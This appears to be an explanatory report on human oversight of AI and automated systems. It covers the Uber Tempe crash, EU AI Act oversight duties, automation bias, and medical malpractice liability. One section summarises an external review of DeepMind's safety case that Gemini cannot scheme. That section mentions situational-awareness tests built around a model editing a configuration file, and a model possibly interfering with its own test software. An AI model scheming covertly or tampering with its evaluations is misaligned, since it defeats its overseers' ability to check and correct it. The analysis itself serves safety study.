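**Authority to stop.** Since the Tempe crash, any employee of the division can report a concern and request that testing stop. But someone else still makes the decision, and that person may be under pressure to continue. Even formal authority may not be enough. The Polish advisers could officially change a job seeker's group, but their managers discouraged it. The crash does not show whether authority to stop would have helped, because the only person in the car was not watching. The main argument for giving employees this authority is that people can die while whoever sees the danger looks for a manager.

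**Incident and near-miss reporting.** Before the crash, Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of colleagues, but using a phone at the wheel was grounds for dismissal, so few had reason to report themselves. The company did find 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and it fired nine and retrained nine. The operator in the crash had won a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road. A hospital that wants to hear about near misses should keep the reports separate from discipline and thank the people who make them. It also has to act on the reports, as the unresolved Patriot problem shows.

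The organisation must monitor all its operators, and a few random checks of each can be enough to detect inattention. If an operator looks down for a third of a trip, a supervisor who views five random moments has an 87% chance of catching her at least once. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. Managers also have to compare the whole group's current behaviour with its past behaviour. If every nurse's average checking time falls from 20 seconds to eight over a year, no individual will stand out from her colleagues. The fall is a good reason to test the nurses, although it does not prove that they miss more errors.

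Someone in the organisation has to approve each software update, record which version is running, and be able to restore the previous one. Approval must not delay every change, because at Dhahran the danger came from an update that had not arrived. Urgent safety fixes therefore need a deadline and a faster approval process, with testing focused on what the fix could break.

A hospital needs one named person who can suspend the AI software, has a budget for testing it, and does not earn a bonus for shorter queues. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also held that duty, without experience in safety management. The division later created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams and hired experienced people to run it. The evidence that having one responsible person reduces accidents is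 indirect, because the NTSB inferred from a single crash that the lack of a safety manager was important.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

AI developers have begun to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini's test results suggested it lacked these abilities.

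Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's argument that its model was unable to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness followed one pattern, in which the model had to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model did not reliably do what the tests measured, and weak evidence that it lacked the ability in real use.

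The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, though nobody had hidden anything. A defender of DeepMind could reply that this was an accident and the safety case was about scheming, although its main claim was broader. The example does more to weaken another premise, that ordinary oversight of employees prevents severe harm and would also restrain an AI. The reviewers could not tell from the safety case who would review the model's work, who could approve it or how quickly anyone could intervene.

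Their broader argument is that tests of a model cannot justify deployment without evidence about process and organisation. They describe four gaps, any one of which they consider enough to undermine the case:

- Test results for one version may not apply to the next. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.
- The test software may itself be faulty, or the model may have interfered with it.
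- Nothing in the results commits the company to keep its oversight in place when competitors move faster.
- The results cannot show whether the people who ran and interpreted the tests were competent and free to report problems.

The review is limited because the reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They also had little contact with the company, which may have relevant processes that it did not describe. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field, not just DeepMind's work. They argue for organisational evidence by pointing to established practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, but they do not measure how much such evidence improves predictions of harm. Still, the gap about versions is hard to dispute, since updates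 can introduce new errors.

### The risk of paperwork

An outsider who asks for evidence about an organisation will mostly receive documents, which are easy to produce. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had a phone ban, a disciplinary scale and a policy of testing operators for drugs. The operator had never taken a drug test for the company, and did not take one after the crash, although the policy required it. An auditor who read only the policy booklet would not have learned this. AI makes such documents even easier to produce. Siddique reports that some vendors promise to cut the effort of safety certification by 60 to 80%. Barrett and colleagues partly accept this objection, warning that a safety case helps only where people use it to understand the risks and do not treat it as a "compliance deliverable".

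One response is to ask for the records that a working control should produce. Uber kept records of recordings only when they revealed a violation, so it could not show how often supervisors had checked them. A dated log of every check, including those that found nothing, would have exposed the neglect.

| Policy on paper | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Supervisors check operators | A log of all random checks |
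| Anyone can stop the system | Past stops, and what happened to the people who ordered them |
| Staff report near misses | Changes that followed from reports |
| Someone approves each update | Updates that the approver delayed or rejected |
| Reviewers have enough time | Measured minutes per case on busy shifts |

People can fake or game these records too. A year without a stop may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to act. Unannounced checks and planted errors are harder to fake because the result depends on what operators do at the time. An outside review recommended unannounced checks to Uber after the crash. Barrett and colleagues also want outside reviewers to see logs, near misses and proof that the controls operated. They want these reviewers to begin by trying to show that the system is unsafe. A single round of their own review took about four months of one person's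 work, which a large developer can staff more easily than a small clinic.

Another reply is that tests of the technology are also hard to verify. Industries where a failure could be catastrophic often aim for a failure probability of about one in a billion, and Barrett and colleagues point out that no known method can establish this from a system's outputs alone. An organisation that rejected all evidence open to doubt would have to reject its model tests too.

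In 2019 Uber expected to need four to five years to put its full safety management system in place. Suppliers replace AI models much faster than that, so an organisation that waits for a complete system will supervise several generations of models without one. Long before the full system is ready, it can log its checks, name someone responsible for oversight and give operators the power to stop work.

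## Authority, liability and legal duties of oversight

European Union law will soon require that operators be able to stop many AI systems. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that shortlist job applicants or sort emergency patients. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 places duties on deployers, the organisations that use them. For triage software, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

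### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Under Article 14, the provider must enable operators to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Operators must be able to | At the triage desk |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The nurse knows that it often misjudges patients on beta blockers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to follow such scores too readily |
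| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what "80% sure" refers to |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | She can change a score or sort a patient herself |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can switch it off without losing the waiting list |

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU AI Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says it may be the first that any EU law has named. But the Act only requires providers to help operators stay aware of the bias, and teaching students about it only partly helped in Skitka's experiment.

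Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls are suitable. If it has reason to think the system endangers people, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

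Neither article sets a minimum detection rate, time per case or number of staff. A hospital could therefore produce a training certificate for every nurse but give each one only 20 seconds per patient. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that meets the requirement for "necessary support".

### When the duties apply

Neither article applies yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new dates.

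| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already regulated for safety, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Triage software can belong to both groups, so a hospital should ask its supplier which date the supplier is working to, and why.

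The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no official standard for designing human oversight.

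The Digital Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to "take measures to support" that understanding, a requirement that is easier to satisfy with a short online course.

### Who answers for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act places responsibility for automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two parties involved. Article 14 addresses the provider, which controls the screen, the instructions and any warnings. But the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where tiredness, workload, training and accountability also contribute to it. Only the hospital, not the supplier of the triage software, can put a second nurse on the night shift, yet Article 26, which covers deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias.

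They propose to close this gap by reading the two articles together. If the legislators considered the bias serious enough to name, the "training" and "support" that deployers owe their operators should cover it. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it, and a hospital's lawyer could reply that the legislators named the bias in one article and left it out of the other.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty just by adding a sentence about automation bias to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nothing should not count. They also see a risk that a provider worried about fines will overcorrect and design its system to make operators doubt it. Operators would then change some correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

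A violation is hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval does not show why the operator gave it. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in experiments, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting the work after an accident would cost too much. They think the practical route is for experts to examine the records, including when operators made each decision. For example, if a reviewer approved 200 benefit refusals at four seconds each, an expert could testify that nobody can read a file that fast.

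The parties will often disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's test, but the groups differ by only one person. A recruiter who accepts the shortlist may be deferring to the machine or may have sensibly concluded that the process was fair. EU discrimination law might not settle the matter, because it relies more on context than on fixed ratios.

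This difficulty is smaller where a right answer exists. A regulator could ask a hospital for the results of tests with planted errors. These could show that the hospital's oversight is ineffective without proof that bias caused one nurse's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing every oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but expect legislators to find it too expensive. They suggest that the standards should at least refer to current research on how people work with AI.

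Article 14 may not apply to some systems on the Annex III list, because a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk. One possible ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence, without proper human review, an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. The provider has to document its reasoning and authorities can ask to see it, but nobody has to check it before the system goes on sale.

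### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

In September 2025 the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, listed assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much from oversight. The assumptions include the following.

| Assumption | The EDPS's counterexample |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for | Tesla's Autopilot and the white trailer |
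| The system will hand over to a person in unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker, which missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | HART, a risk-scoring tool used by police in Durham, England |
| Operators have the authority to decide | The algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
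| People and machines work better together | The Boeing 737 MAX |

Two of the examples fit less well. Babylon's software made dangerous errors when it missed heart attacks, but this does not show that it recognised those cases as unusual and failed to pass them on. The 737 MAX is a poor test of teamwork between people and machines, because the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

The HART tool rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating, which raises the question of whether such decisions legally count as automated. The EDPS recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and design its safeguards accordingly. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.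 In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The exam case concerns authority above the level of a single operator. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Protests by students, who had no official role in oversight, led the government to abandon the calculated grades within days.

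### Can oversight rules do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart. In his view, the policies then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that could not justify using an inaccurate fraud detector on its own can defend it by pointing to the official who reviews each accusation. If an accusation is false, the agency and its supplier can blame that official.

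The harm such a rule does depends on what the agency would have done without it. If Michigan would have run its fraud software with no reviewers, poor review may have spared some people a false accusation. If the promise of review persuaded the agency to adopt software it would otherwise have rejected, the rule helped cause the false accusations. Green's evidence that people are poor overseers is strong, but it is much harder to show what an agency would have done under a different rule.

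Defenders of oversight can reply that it does more than catch errors. A person who loses a benefit needs someone who will hear the objection and can reverse the decision. Reviewing an objection is easier than monitoring, because the claimant points to the likely error and supplies facts the software never had, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed appointment. The reviewer also doesn't have to stay alert through long runs of correct decisions. A hearing treats the claimant as someone owed an answer and makes an identifiable official accountable for the outcome.

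The reply is a persuasive defence of appeals but a weaker one of routine approval, because an official who clicks "confirm" after four seconds gives the claimant no hearing and little dignity. Appeals also help only people who know about the decision and can contest it.

Legislators could also make oversight conditional on proof that it works, as Green himself proposes. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, to present evidence that its operators can do their assigned job, and to submit both to public review before deployment. His critics can accept most of that and still want a human to hear appeals. The AI Act has no such general requirement, though regulators could move towards one through their interpretation of the word "effectively" in Article 14.

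### The moral crumple zone

Holding someone accountable does little good if they could not have prevented the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

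One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public attention focused mainly on the pilots' serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The fatal crash in Tempe is a less clear example. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had not chosen the braking delay or removed the second crew member, but she could have put her phone away. Uber also settled with the victim's family, so it did not escape all the consequences. Elish's idea is most useful here for dividing the blame according to who could have prevented each failure.

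Operators should sometimes be accountable. In the later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people who were accountable for accuracy made fewer errors. Liability is dangerous when it punishes operators more for disagreeing with a machine than for following it.

### Malpractice and disagreement with AI

American research suggests that doctors may face greater liability if they reject an AI's correct finding. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 23 November, reports that mock jurors side with the patient more often when a radiologist has rejected such a finding. The result comes from an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025.

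Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The brain bleed case gave these results:

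| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Some of this penalty is reasonable, because a radiologist who has received a warning has more reason to look again than one who has not. But a jury sees only the warnings that turned out to be right. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, of which 10 show a real bleed, and a radiologist dismisses the 90 false alarms and one real bleed. She was right in 90 of 91 dismissals, but only the mistake can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed. Jurors who learn how often the AI is wrong can put that mistake in context, and Bettelheim reports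 that fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they had this information.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether accepting or rejecting an AI's advice affects how people in the United States and Germany judge a doctor's decision. Lay juries often decide American malpractice cases, while German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The study's 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians each read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

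The researchers report that accepting advice to give standard care looked more reasonable than rejecting it, but accepting nonstandard advice looked about as reasonable as rejecting it. This comparison mixes the effect of following advice with the effect of giving standard care, because a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also departs from standard care. Grouping the same averages by the dose the patient received separates the two effects.

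| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For either dose, all three groups rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. Among American adults, ratings were about 0.4 points higher with the AI's agreement, whichever dose the doctor gave. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, this effect roughly cancelled the advantage of giving standard care, so doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected the recommendation.

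Participants in these experiments judged doctors from short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The experiments also did not test whether doctors defer to AI out of fear of being sued. But doctors can respond to that risk before any verdict, and Bernstein worries that they will order unnecessary scans and examinations to protect themselves. Many of the surveyed Canadian judges and lawyers likewise favoured risk software because it protected them.

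The order of work also affects how jurors see the doctor. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged, leaving the patient with brain damage. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with the result. A hospital might therefore adopt the judge-first rule because it protects doctors in court, although Schlicker and colleagues found no sign that it helped physicians catch a failing AI's errors. The experiment cannot show whether jurors valued the second reading or the independent first one, and AJMC (2026) notes that it did not test cases in which the AI also misses the problem.

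### What an operator needs to disagree safely

A nurse who wants to dismiss a sepsis alarm needs the legal and practical means to do so. If 11 in 12 alarms are false, her training should cover that error rate, and the jury should hear it if a patient sues. She also needs enough time to look at the patient and a quick way to record what she saw.

Recording a decision should take a nurse the same effort whether she agrees or disagrees with the software. If a hospital requires a written justification for every changed score but none for an accepted one, it makes agreeing easier. It could instead ask for a one-line reason in a random sample of both. When a decision causes harm, managers should review it just as closely if the nurse followed the software as if she overruled it.

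Some disagreements with the AI are riskier than others. Raising the grey, sweating man from 4 to 2 wastes some of the department's time if the nurse is wrong, so one click should be enough. Dismissing a warning can lead to a patient's death, so she should be able to get a second opinion within minutes from a colleague who has not yet seen the AI's output. Requiring a second opinion for every change would mostly discourage the safe changes.

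Records can be used against her as well as in her defence. If the log shows that she first chose the right score and then gave way to a wrong one, a patient's lawyer will use it. That is a drawback of keeping good evidence, but it may also give her a reason to stand by a sound judgement. The hospital should tell her in writing that it will defend her and cover her legal costs when she overrules the software in good faith and records her reason.

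*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. Complete protection would go too far, because doctors who cannot be held liable have less reason to check. The AMA has a better case for sharing responsibility. It assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). It also wants developers to carry liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance data (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Nurses cannot obtain those data themselves, but hospitals can refuse to buy software that comes without them.
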